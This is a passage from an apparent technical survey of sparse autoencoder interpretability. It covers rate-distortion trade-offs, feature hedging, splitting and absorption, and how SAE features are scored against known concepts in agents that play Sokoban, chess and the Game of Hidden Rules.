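The identity gives the extra rate directly. A monosemantic SAE that matches the mixed SAE's distortion of 0.2 needs a rate of at least 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the mixed one. In general, let δ be the largest distortion among the monosemantic SAEs that do at least as well as the best polysemantic SAE with a rate cap of k. Then every one of those monosemantic SAEs has

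R ≥ (average number of concepts present) − δ > k.

The last inequality depends on the assumption that no monosemantic SAE within the cap reconstructs as well as the polysemantic one. The theorem therefore measures how much worse reconstruction gets when monosemanticity is required, if it gets worse at all. Showing that it gets worse takes a direct comparison like the one in the table.

Mencattini and colleagues make such comparisons for three concepts and two features. With k = 2, a joint feature for concepts 1 and 2 plus a feature for concept 3 works better than separate features for concepts 2 and 3 exactly when concepts 1 and 2 occur together more often than concept 2 occurs without concept 1. With more concepts, the number of possible codes grows too quickly to list them all.

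### What the assumptions change

The identity and the extra rate require concepts at right angles and features that are zero-one combinations of concepts. The exact conditions for mixing also require an SAE without offsets. The researchers assume that the encoder and decoder of a monosemantic SAE use the same directions, and they prove that this assumption involves no loss of generality. They present the results as principles about optimal codes rather than exact descriptions of real SAEs.

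Real SAEs don't have the zero-one restriction and can activate a feature at partial strength, which makes the example favor mixing more. When B occurs alone, the joint feature can fire at half strength and reconstruct ½A + ½B, which has a squared error of 0.5 instead of 1. This lowers the distortion of {A+B, A} from 0.2 to 0.1.

Allowing an offset has the opposite effect. Suppose the SAE's decoder always adds A + B, and its two features mean "subtract A" and "subtract B". Neither fires when both concepts are present, and when one concept is missing, the feature that subtracts it fires. The reconstruction is perfect, the rate is 0.5, and P is 0 because it doesn't depend on sign. This works only because every input contains at least one of the concepts. If both were usually absent, the same offset would leave an error of 1 on most inputs.

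Most SAEs have offsets, so this is a real limitation. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without a tradeoff requires changing the training data rather than the architecture, but in the A/B example, adding an offset is enough.

### Simulations

In their main simulation, Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present per input. They varied k from 1 to 8 and the strength of a penalty on P from 0 to 100, using seven random seeds. Lowering P raised the distortion when the rate was tightly capped and raised the rate when the distortion was tightly capped.

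Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the simulation shows that the trade-off still occurs when that assumption fails. It is less clear that co-occurrence caused the mixing there. If the concepts were independent, only about 12% of inputs would contain two or more, and the overlaps between directions may cause some of the mixing.

A smaller simulation has four concepts at right angles, each present with probability 0.2, and an SAE with three features, two of which can be active at once. The features start out nearly monosemantic. During training they rotate into mixtures of concepts, and the distortion falls below the lowest distortion a monosemantic SAE can reach at the same rate.

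This doesn't follow from the zero-one model. If the concepts are independent, any two of them coincide in 4% of inputs, while each occurs without the other in 16%, so a joint feature should do worse. It does better because it can fire at partial strength. A monosemantic SAE has to drop one concept, which adds at least 0.2 to the average error. A feature halfway between two concepts makes an error of 0.5 when either is alone, which adds only 2 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.16.

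That advantage also depends on the autoencoder having no offset. An offset can supply the average amount of a dropped concept, which reduces the error from dropping it to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as the error from mixing.

### Hedging when features run short

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a learned offset and a single feature on data containing two concepts, present in 25% and 20% of inputs. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented only the more common one, and the offset included 0.2 times the other's direction.

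When the concepts were correlated, the feature mixed them. If the second concept appeared only alongside the first, the feature's cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. If the concepts tended not to appear together, the feature included a negative amount of the second. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for concepts that were positively correlated but could also occur separately. With two features, the SAE learned the correlated pair correctly.

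The offset probably explains why the two groups disagree about correlation. Without an offset, the SAE also has to reconstruct the average activation, so the raw frequency of co-occurrence matters. With an offset, the features only need to reconstruct departures from the average, and correlation describes how those departures vary together.

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on language models. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. A shift suggests that the old features had been encoding part of what the new ones now represent. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer features but still present at 65,536.

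### Feature splitting and absorption

Adding features causes different problems. One is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. This split does little harm, because someone looking for either feature can still find it.

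Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept is present only if a broader one is. In the A/B example, suppose B never occurs without A. The features {A+B, A} then reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active feature. The A feature appears to detect A, but it is inactive whenever B is present.

An L1 penalty also favours mixing the concepts. For an input with both concepts, two separate features of strength 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one feature along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, about 1.41.

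In the Gemma SAEs, one feature seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature specific to "short" fires instead. This second feature is only slightly aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the first, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing the part of the feature that lay along the probe eliminated this effect.

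They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, measured against probes.

P would flag the A+B feature but not the gap in the A feature, because the A feature's direction represents only A. A single-concept score based on directions alone can therefore pass a feature that fails to fire where it should.

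*HiPACE* (2026) describes another way to use fewer features, which is to represent several related concepts by what they share. Suppose k related concepts are active, and each differs from the shared direction by a part of length α. Using only the shared feature leaves an error of kα² and reduces the penalty by k − 1 units. This gives a lower total loss when the penalty weight λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two concepts with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

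Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a general reason for splitting and absorption. With an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, an optimal SAE never has one feature that fires only when another is active. It therefore can't have both a "dog" feature that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" feature that fires on labradors. Either "dog" splits into breeds, or it fires only on dogs not covered by another feature. Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no pairs that violated this rule on text like the SAE's training data, but did find violations on French, German and computer code.

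Dorrell also shows that when features are plentiful, they keep splitting until each distinct direction in the data, measured from the offset, has its own feature. This weakens the test of training a larger SAE to see whether a two-peaked feature splits. The two groups of screens may get separate features because they differ in other ways, even if the network represents something they share.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a partial check for mixed concepts. Larger SAEs can learn a feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". The researchers trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions, which split features into about four simpler parts on average. This may not work as well for the Ms. Pac-Man SAEs, since the second SAE would have only a few hundred live features to train on.

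### When an autoencoder can recover the concepts

An autoencoder gains less from mixing concepts as the concepts become rarer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that an SAE with enough features recovers the true concepts when they are extremely rare and their directions don't overlap positively. When concepts are that rare, almost every input contains at most one.

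Otherwise, recovery can fail. In one of their examples, the network stores two concepts in opposite directions on one line, and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 come out of the SAE as 0.2 and 0.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that their training method, which adjusts each feature's threshold to control how often it fires, recovers every concept if the activations are sparse mixtures that meet certain conditions. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to applying the sparsity rule to each input separately, and reports reducing both without worsening reconstruction.

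These results don't contradict the trade-off, which applies to the best SAE of a given kind. An SAE that hasn't reached that optimum in training can improve on several measures at once.

### What this explains in an agent

Applying these results to agents is an inference, but agents seem likely to have data that favours mixing. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, "recently ate a power-up" and "ghosts are edible" nearly always occur together, so a single feature would encode both efficiently.

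The agent's habits also make some concepts occur together, such as the place and direction of travel in the description of feature 748. Starting games from varied positions, or adding rollouts from other agents, would change how often these concepts occur together and might let the autoencoder separate them without changing the policy.

It is hard to say how strong the pressure is in DuPlessie's SAEs. The generous cap of 50 active features should weaken it, but the many dead features make the SAEs effectively narrower, which favours hedging.

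Absorption could affect agents too. A feature that seems to detect a nearby ghost might not fire in one part of the maze because a more specific feature fires there instead. To find this gap, someone would have to check screens where a ghost is nearby, not only screens where the feature fires.

Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain a feature that fires in situations that never coincide, so it probably doesn't explain feature 63 in Ms. Pac-Man. If A and B never occur together, the dictionary {A, B} reconstructs every input with one active feature, and a joint feature only adds error.

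Overlapping directions could explain why a feature mixes concepts, though the toy model excludes them. Suppose concepts A and B never occur together, are equally common, and have directions with a cosine of 0.5. If the SAE has only one feature for both, pointing it at A gives a squared error of 0.75 whenever B is present. Pointing it halfway between them gives an error of 0.25 for each, which lowers the total error by a third. The directions for two situations that call for the same move may well overlap in this way just before the policy's output.

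## Sokoban and chess: features compared with known moves and plans

In a toy model, researchers can compare each SAE feature with the true concepts because they put the concepts there. A trained agent's true concepts are unknown, but in board games researchers can partly make up for this by comparing features with facts about the position, such as which targets are empty or which pieces are under attack, and with the agent's next moves. A short program can compute the facts, and the game record contains the moves. Researchers have made this comparison for agents that play Sokoban and chess.

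### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off and gains 10 for finishing the level. Its network, DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million parameters. It learned over about 2 billion steps through an actor-critic method, in which one network outputs both move preferences and an estimate of future reward.

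The network has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so it has a memory, unlike the Ms. Pac-Man agents. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board, called channels.

This hidden state contains a plan. Given its values at a square, a linear probe predicts which way a box will next move from there, and it gets at least 90% of moves right 50 steps before they happen.

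The researchers trained SAEs on the 32 numbers at a single square, separately for each layer, so each feature's activations form a map of the board. They tried TopK SAEs with k from 4 to 16 and 512 to 2,048 features. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable on inspection. The features they describe come from the last layer, with k = 8.

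Reading one square at a time makes the task easier than in Ms. Pac-Man, where a single list of 512 numbers has to represent the whole screen. A ghost in the upper right and a ghost in the lower left may therefore need different directions in activation space. The Sokoban network has 32 numbers for each square, so they don't have to represent location, only what is on the square and what will happen next.

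### Precision, recall and F1

To test whether a feature stands for a concept, the researchers compared where it fires with where the concept is present. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature fires. A feature that fires once, correctly, has perfect precision and almost no recall, and a feature that always fires has perfect recall and poor precision. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

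F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The SAE feature for "the agent will move left next" has a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 63.2%. For every 1,000 squares labelled "left", it fires on 632, misses 368, and also fires on about 26 squares with another label, for an F1 of 76.2%. The best single channel for the same concept has 846 hits, 154 misses and about 143 false alarms, for an F1 of 85.1%. The channel makes more than five times as many false alarms, but it scores higher because it misses far fewer left moves.

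An F1 score also depends on how common the concept is. A probe for whether the Sokoban agent is walking in a circle without touching a box scored 31.0%, while a probe that always answers yes would score 12.8%. If the agent chose its four moves equally often, a feature that was always active would score 40% on each move.

### SAE features against single channels

The researchers found SAE features for seven concepts: the agent's four possible next moves, the target squares, the targets and boxes not yet matched up, and the solved targets. They compared each feature with the best single channel and, for the moves, with a linear probe on all the hidden-state channels. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The score for the "down" channel was calculated from its precision of 98.4% and recall of 80.8%.

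| Concept | Channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves down next | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Agent moves left next | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Agent moves right next | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |

The SAE feature for "up" scored 84.1%. Across the four moves, SAE features scored 5.9 points lower than channels on average. The probe matched the channel for "left" and "right" and scored about three points higher for "down".

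The SAE's move features have a precision of 94–98% but a recall of only 63–79%, so most of their errors are misses. With k = 8, a move feature may fail to fire at a square because other features activate more strongly there. Absorption by a more specific feature, such as one for moving left towards a box, would produce the same pattern. A list of the features that fire on the missed squares would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

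For the four moves and the targets, the layer shows little sign of superposition, so an SAE had no overlapping directions to separate. If the layer stored these concepts in overlapping directions spread over many channels, each channel would respond to several of them. A probe that uses all the channels would then beat any single channel by a wide margin, and an SAE that found the right directions would also beat the single channels, but neither happened.

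Channel 7 is strongly positive at unsolved targets and boxes and strongly negative at solved targets. The two kinds of target can share one number, as in h = f₁ − f₂, without interfering, because a square cannot be solved and unsolved at once. An SAE feature can't be negative, so the SAE gave each concept its own feature. Prieto and colleagues' definition counts opposite directions as overlapping, so this pair is in superposition, though the overlap is harmless. The researchers' conclusion that single channels are about as monosemantic as SAE features holds for this channel only if its positive and negative values count as separate units.

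### What the channels encode

The comparison covers seven concepts, each of which already had a channel that matched it well, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network, 32 in each layer, and sorted them by hand.

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Where a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
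| Where the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| No label | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first, second and fifth groups "path channels." If a box-down channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box down from there. The plan is thus visible as a line of active squares from a box to a target.

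To test whether the network uses the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels carry over from the previous step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for earlier edits along the probes' directions.

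The probe for the agent's path had an F1 of 72.3%, but changing the information it read rarely changed the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to probes putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A high F1 shows that a unit carries information about a concept, but an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

The network often uses several channels for what looks like one concept, such as six for box-down moves, which is the reverse of superposition. One reason is speed. Each convolution can pass information only one square further, so the plan extends faster when more layers carry it. The other reason is timing, since some channels represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will pass through a square going right and a second box will later pass through it going down, a long-term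 channel holds the second move until the first is over.

Other channels carry more than one meaning:

- One channel in the first layer represents squares where a box will move down, and also squares where the agent will move up, left or right.
- A long-term box-down channel sometimes responds to the agent's moves to the right.
- A channel in the second layer is positive where a box will move left and negative where a box will move right.

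The third case is another pair of opposites on one line. The first case is hard to describe as a single concept. Several of the 29 combined channels may still be monosemantic under a broader description, such as "something will pass through here".

Thirteen of the combined channels are in the last layer, whose SAE features appear in the comparison. An SAE could have helped most there, by splitting mixed channels into clean directions, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that every interpretable SAE feature was already present in a single channel. Either the mixed channels contain no cleaner directions or the SAE missed them.

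One of the 13 may be channel 17, which scored 97.8% as a detector of targets. Taufeeque and colleagues list a last-layer channel 17 among the combined ones. The numbering appears to match, since the four channels that scored best for the next move are the same four they identify as passing that move to the output. If both are the same channel, it may respond strongly to targets and more weakly to planned moves, and a test that only counts a unit as on or off can miss a weaker second response.

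Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their labels with a linear regression that predicts each channel's activation from the board and the future moves. The correlation between predicted and true activations averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels (44% of the variance), 48.0% for combined channels and 40.2% for channels without a label. They call these correlations lower bounds because yes-or-no labels can't reproduce gradual changes or plans that the network computed but did not follow. Path channels also appeared in four more networks trained from different starting weights, so this layout is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

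### Contrastive autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations. In training, a frozen copy of the network plays against itself using the search, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. This is reinforcement learning, but the network learns from records of self-play, whereas the Sokoban network learns directly from reward.

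SAE and probing studies of Othello and chess often use language models trained to predict the next move in game records. These models were not trained to win, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features that represent plans. A single position may not reveal a plan, so Poupart compared two ways of continuing from the same position, a better one and a worse one, as ranked by Leela's own outputs. Each SAE input joins the activation for the starting position to the activation for a later position in one of the two lines. The code has two parts. The c-features should represent what the two lines have in common, and the d-features should represent what separates them. An extra loss encourages this division:

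‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

Here + marks the better line, − marks the worse one, and ⊙ multiplies the two codes entry by entry. The first term is zero if the c-features have the same values in both lines. The second is zero if no d-feature is active in both. Poupart added a term that makes the c-features reconstruct the starting position and another that trains a linear probe to tell from the d-features which line is better.

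The SAE has 2,048 features, of which 73 are active on average, and it explains 81% of the variance. Poupart shows one feature that seems to follow the safety of pieces and another that seems to follow threats by rooks. Both examples are hand-picked and judged from the 16 samples that activated them most.

Poupart's checks for spurious correlation are more informative than the examples. The first tested whether a new linear probe could distinguish better lines from worse ones on unseen positions. The probe reached an F1 of 0.566 using the d-features, 0.537 using the c-features and 0.578 using both. In the discussion, Poupart writes that the c-features scored higher, but the reported F1 is higher for the d-features. Since guessing would give about 0.5, the d-features contain very little of the information they were meant to capture about which line is better. This may be partly because the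 SAE reads one square at a time, and a single square rarely contains enough information to compare lines.

The second check grouped the samples once by their c-features and once by their d-features. The two groupings were almost unrelated, which suggests that the two parts of the code represent different things. But neither grouping was clearly more specific to a square, a line of play or the better continuation.

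Poupart also found two kinds of unwanted features. Some are active on nearly every square for one sequence of moves and inactive otherwise, so they work like entries in a lookup table. Others follow a single square. One of these fires mostly on a1, the lower left corner, and sometimes on a8, the upper left. Both occupy the same position in the network's input, because Leela receives the board flipped when Black is to move, which puts a8 where a1 is for White. The feature looks polysemantic only when the researcher draws the board without the flip.

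Reading features one by one takes a lot of expert time, so Poupart built an automatic taxonomy. An algorithm groups features with similar activation patterns, then merges the groups into larger ones to form a tree. Many features didn't fit any group. Decoder directions were no more alike within a group than between groups. Two features can thus fire in similar situations while pointing in unrelated directions, so comparing only their directions would miss the similarity.

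### How a 2026 study judged sparse features in a stronger chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4. BT4 is a 15-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and represents each of the 64 squares by 1,024 numbers. Without search, it found the right move in 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move and 70.7% of those with a checkmate in five.

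They trained sparse replacements for parts of the network instead of plain SAEs. A transcoder learns to produce a fully connected block's output from its input through a TopK code, so its features describe a step of the computation. A second module, Lorsa, does the same for attention, the operation that moves information between squares. Each module has 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active on each square. The training positions came from games on the website Lichess, not the network's own games, so how often concepts occur together reflects the habits of the site's players instead of the agent's.

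Three chess players rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked, without knowing which kind they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The players also found the features more complex than the neurons, so the features' higher consistency doesn't come from simpler concepts.

The chess result is the opposite of the Sokoban result. Chess has far more concepts to represent, and many of them are rare. Toy models develop superposition under these conditions. The measurements also differ, since one study used F1 scores for a few concepts and the other used opinions about whole features.

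Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of about two dozen features and measured precision and recall. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation exceeded 10% of its maximum.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square to which the preferred move leads | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square from which the preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
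| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Own queen or rook can give checkmate here | 64.5% | 75.2% |

They attribute low recall to feature splitting, since their rules are coarser than the features. This is plausible for the starting square, where a feature that covers 1.7% of cases can hardly be the only one. F1 would then be misleading, because this feature has an F1 of about 3% even though 88% of its activations fit the label.

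Low precision matters more for polysemanticity. Lin and colleagues suggest that weak activations on irrelevant squares inflate the false alarm count, but a second concept would also cause false alarms. For the last feature in the table, more than a third of the activations don't fit the label. Grouping these would show whether they are scattered noise or come from a second situation, like the one found for feature 63 in Ms. Pac-Man.

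Their interventions also test the labels. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network assigned this move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and ablating the "own pawn" feature on that square raised it to 90.6%. The similar result is good evidence that the feature means "own pawn" there.

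In the same position, the researchers took a feature for the squares that an opponent's rook defends and copied its activation onto the pawn that the queen could take. The probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as defended. Both tests use a single position chosen as an illustration, so they can't rule out that a feature means something else in other positions.

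### Whether labels find only what the experimenter expected

All of these scores can only test concepts that somebody thought to label. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the label for box movements records the next direction in which a box will leave a square. If one box will leave a square going right and another will later leave it going down, a long-term box-down channel is correctly active, but the label is "right", so the activation counts as a false positive. Taufeeque and colleagues found the distinction between short-term and long-term plans only when they looked at the channels themselves.

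Conversely, the researchers had a concept of walking in circles and good evidence that the agent does it to gain time for planning, but the probe's low score suggested that the network doesn't represent whether the agent is walking in a circle.

Lin and colleagues argue that sparse features avoid the problem because training finds them without labels, including features that match no human concept. This is true of finding features, but judging whether a feature is a single concept still requires a description that someone can check, and the rules Lin and colleagues use depend on human chess knowledge as much as a probe's labels do. They also tested only features they had an interpretation for, and acknowledge that others remain hard to interpret. Poupart's taxonomy needs no labels to build, but someone has to work out what each group means.

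The objection therefore applies more to low scores than to high ones. A feature with an F1 of 40% may mix two concepts, represent one narrow concept that the label groups with others, or represent a single concept that nobody has named. It may also be one of several features that match the concept only as a group. But if 98% of a feature's activations fit the label, as they do for the "down" feature in Sokoban, a second meaning can account for at most 2% of them.

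That limit applies only to the tested positions and to activations above the threshold, and the score still has to be compared with a random feature's. A feature can also stay within the limit despite having a rare second meaning. If ghost screens had made up one in fifty of feature 63's activations in Ms. Pac-Man, the feature would still have passed, with a precision of 98%.

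## Hidden rules and Diplomacy: concepts matched by groups of features

In the chess study by Lin and colleagues, some features had low recall, probably because several features shared one concept. Two studies from 2026 allow for this by scoring several features as a group. One trained an SAE on a small agent that has to work out hidden rules. The other used an SAE from a separate language model to analyse transcripts of an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy.

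### The Game of Hidden Rules agent

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). Each game starts with nine objects on a board. On every move, the agent picks an object and puts it in one of four buckets, and a hidden rule determines whether the move is accepted. Accepted objects leave the board, and the agent's goal is to clear the board with as few rejections as possible. The rule is chosen at random from two options, and the agent is not told which one applies.

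| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules give different answers for every shape, so the outcome of the first move shows which one applies. A perfect agent makes one mistake in half its games and none in the rest.

The policy is a six-layer transformer that represents each piece of its input with 256 numbers. It reads the current board and up to eight earlier rounds, including their outcomes, and outputs the chosen object's two coordinates, then the bucket. The agent first learned to imitate successful moves from a script, which mainly taught it to pick squares that hold an object. It then learned from reward over 10,000 games through advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method. Its weights were frozen before rollouts were collected, so it can adapt within a game only by reading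 its history. In the paper's examples, it opens with a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 after a rejection. The paper doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes.

The SAE reads the activations at the three points where the agent is about to output a coordinate or the bucket. One of its features is numbered 8720, so the SAE has at least 34 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

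### Precision for one feature, recall for many

The researchers labelled each decision with the chosen shape and bucket, which gives eight concepts. For each concept c, they calculated every feature's precision and kept the features whose precision was at least τ. Recall then measures how often at least one of these features fires when the concept is present:

recall(c, τ) = P(any feature with precision ≥ τ fires | c is present)

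Raising τ from 0.30 to 0.98 removes features from the group, so recall cannot rise. The area under the curve of recall against τ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, summarises recall across these thresholds. Group precision is the share of decisions with the concept among those on which any feature in the group fires.

| Concepts | Area under the recall curve | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
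|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

For buckets, even features with a precision of 98% together cover practically every relevant decision. But at a threshold of 0.8, nearly half of the decisions on which a bucket's group fires use a different bucket. If each bucket accounts for a quarter of the moves, the group fires on about 49% of all decisions to cover that quarter. Buckets therefore do better than shapes on the curve but worse on F1, which is about 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes when calculated from the averages in the table.

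A group of features can have low precision even when each feature in it has high precision. Suppose a concept is present in 200 decisions and ten features each fire on all of them. Each feature also fires on 50 other decisions where none of the other nine fire. Every feature then has a precision of 200/250 = 0.8 and passes the threshold. Together they fire on 200 + 10 × 50 = 700 decisions, so the group's precision is 200/700, or about 0.29. Any one of the features already has perfect recall, so the other nine add only false positives.

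The group's precision would stay at 0.8 if all ten features shared the same 50 false alarms, or if each feature fired on a different 20 of the 200 cases and on five false ones of its own. Low group precision therefore suggests that the features fire on the same true cases but on different false ones, which is also how the researchers explain it. As in chess, the errors could be noise or signs that the features have second meanings.

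Features can also end up in a group by chance. A feature that fires only once in the sample has a precision of 1 for one shape and one bucket, whatever it represents. If the buckets are equally common, a feature that fires on three unrelated decisions has a 1 in 64 chance of landing in a given bucket all three times. Among 1,000 such features, about 16 would pass for each bucket. The researchers used 10,000 held-out decisions but don't mention a separate sample for choosing the features.

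Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied features in language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello records. They picked features that identified a board property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, then used them to reconstruct the board in 1,000 other games. They counted a property as present if any of its features fired, but scored the result by F1, so false alarms lowered the score.

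They also measured coverage, the average F1 score of the best single feature for each property. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of an Othello model, warns against treating coverage and board reconstruction as two averages of the same number, because the two are different tasks. Scoring the best single feature in the hidden-rules agent would show whether any one feature represents "bucket 1" or only the group does.

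There is still a good reason to match concepts to groups of features. In a toy model, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that when two concepts appear together, some features that fire for each one alone don't fire, while few unexpected features do. Every decision in the hidden-rules game combines a shape with a bucket, so a single feature could fail to fire even when its concept is present.

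### Shapes and buckets, or pairs of them

The recall test can give a perfect score to an SAE with no shape features and no bucket features. Across the two rules there are eight correct pairs, such as circle with bucket 0 and circle with bucket 1. Suppose the SAE has one feature for each pair and the agent only uses these pairs. The two circle features together cover every circle and never fire on another shape. The features for circle with bucket 1 and star with bucket 1 do the same for bucket 1. All eight concepts would get perfect recall and group precision. This is an extreme form of feature splitting, in which no feature for the broader concept remains.

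One of the study's examples suggests that such features exist. The agent opens a game under rule 1 by sending a triangle to bucket 2, and the game rejects the move. For this decision, the strongest activation in the "triangle" group and the strongest in the "bucket 2" group are both 3.92. It's more likely that one feature belongs to both groups than that two separate features match to two decimal places by coincidence.

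### Opening with a circle

One feature fires at the start of games when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1. This move is right under rule 2 and wrong under rule 1, and it succeeds about half the time. The researchers therefore say the feature matches a strategy of trying one rule before knowing which applies.

The success rate doesn't help to identify the concept, because any sensible opening move succeeds half the time. It does suggest that the feature fires before the agent knows the rule, since a circle sent to bucket 1 after that should nearly always succeed. Three descriptions fit the reported examples, and they differ on other decisions:

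| Decision | "Trying rule 2" | "Circle to bucket 1" | "Opening with circle to bucket 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, circle to bucket 1 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Opening move, triangle to bucket 2 | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Later move, circle to bucket 1 | Silent | Fires | Silent |

The third description, a conjunction of three conditions, fits the evidence with the fewest assumptions. A feature like this isn't polysemantic, because it fires in one kind of situation. But it wouldn't show that the network has a single direction for "trying rule 2". The agent could have four separate features, one for each shape it might open with, that match the concept only as a group. The researchers could check this with the decisions they already have, since the rejected triangle in their example is also an opening move that fits rule 2.

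The agent's habits make it harder to tell what a feature represents. If shapes are equally common, only 7.5% of nine-object boards contain no circle. An agent that prefers to open with circles would therefore do so in most games, and a feature for the first move would look like a feature for circles.

The agent's habits may also explain the description of feature 8720, which fires on successful moves of squares to bucket 2. The agent chooses the move before it learns the outcome, so the feature can't be detecting success. If the agent usually tries rule 2 first, it sends squares to bucket 2 only after a rejected move has shown that rule 1 applies, and by then the move is always correct.

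### What the 64 strongest activations leave out

The researchers described both features from the 64 decisions that activated each one most strongly. If a feature fires on 500 decisions, this leaves out 436, which may differ in kind from the top 64.

Suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(a + b + c − θ), where a is 1 for an opening move, b is 1 for a circle, c is 1 for a move to bucket 1, and each is 0 otherwise. With θ = 2.5, the feature fires only when all three conditions hold, at a strength of 0.5. With θ = 0.5, it fires on every opening move, every circle and every move to bucket 1, at a strength of 0.5 when one condition holds, 1.5 when two hold and 2.5 when all three hold. If the sample contains at least 64 decisions that meet all three conditions, the 64 strongest examples look the same in both cases.

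*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern in a language model. The strongest activations fell on a comma followed by "and", while weaker ones fell on a comma or "and" alone. The paper also notes that showing only the top samples can create a false gap between groups of activations, because the weaker activations that would fill it are missing.

Weak activations are a known source of polysemanticity. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) tried to remove them from language-model SAEs by making each feature either on or off. The features became easier to interpret, but the SAEs also produced uninterpretable features that fired extremely often, which cancelled out the gain. The study also describes a feature for words about searching that did not fire on several such words. The scoring method missed this because it compared the feature's examples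 with random text instead of similar text. A list of a feature's strong activations would also miss such failures, because it doesn't include the opening circles on which the feature failed to fire.

### What the action loss may change

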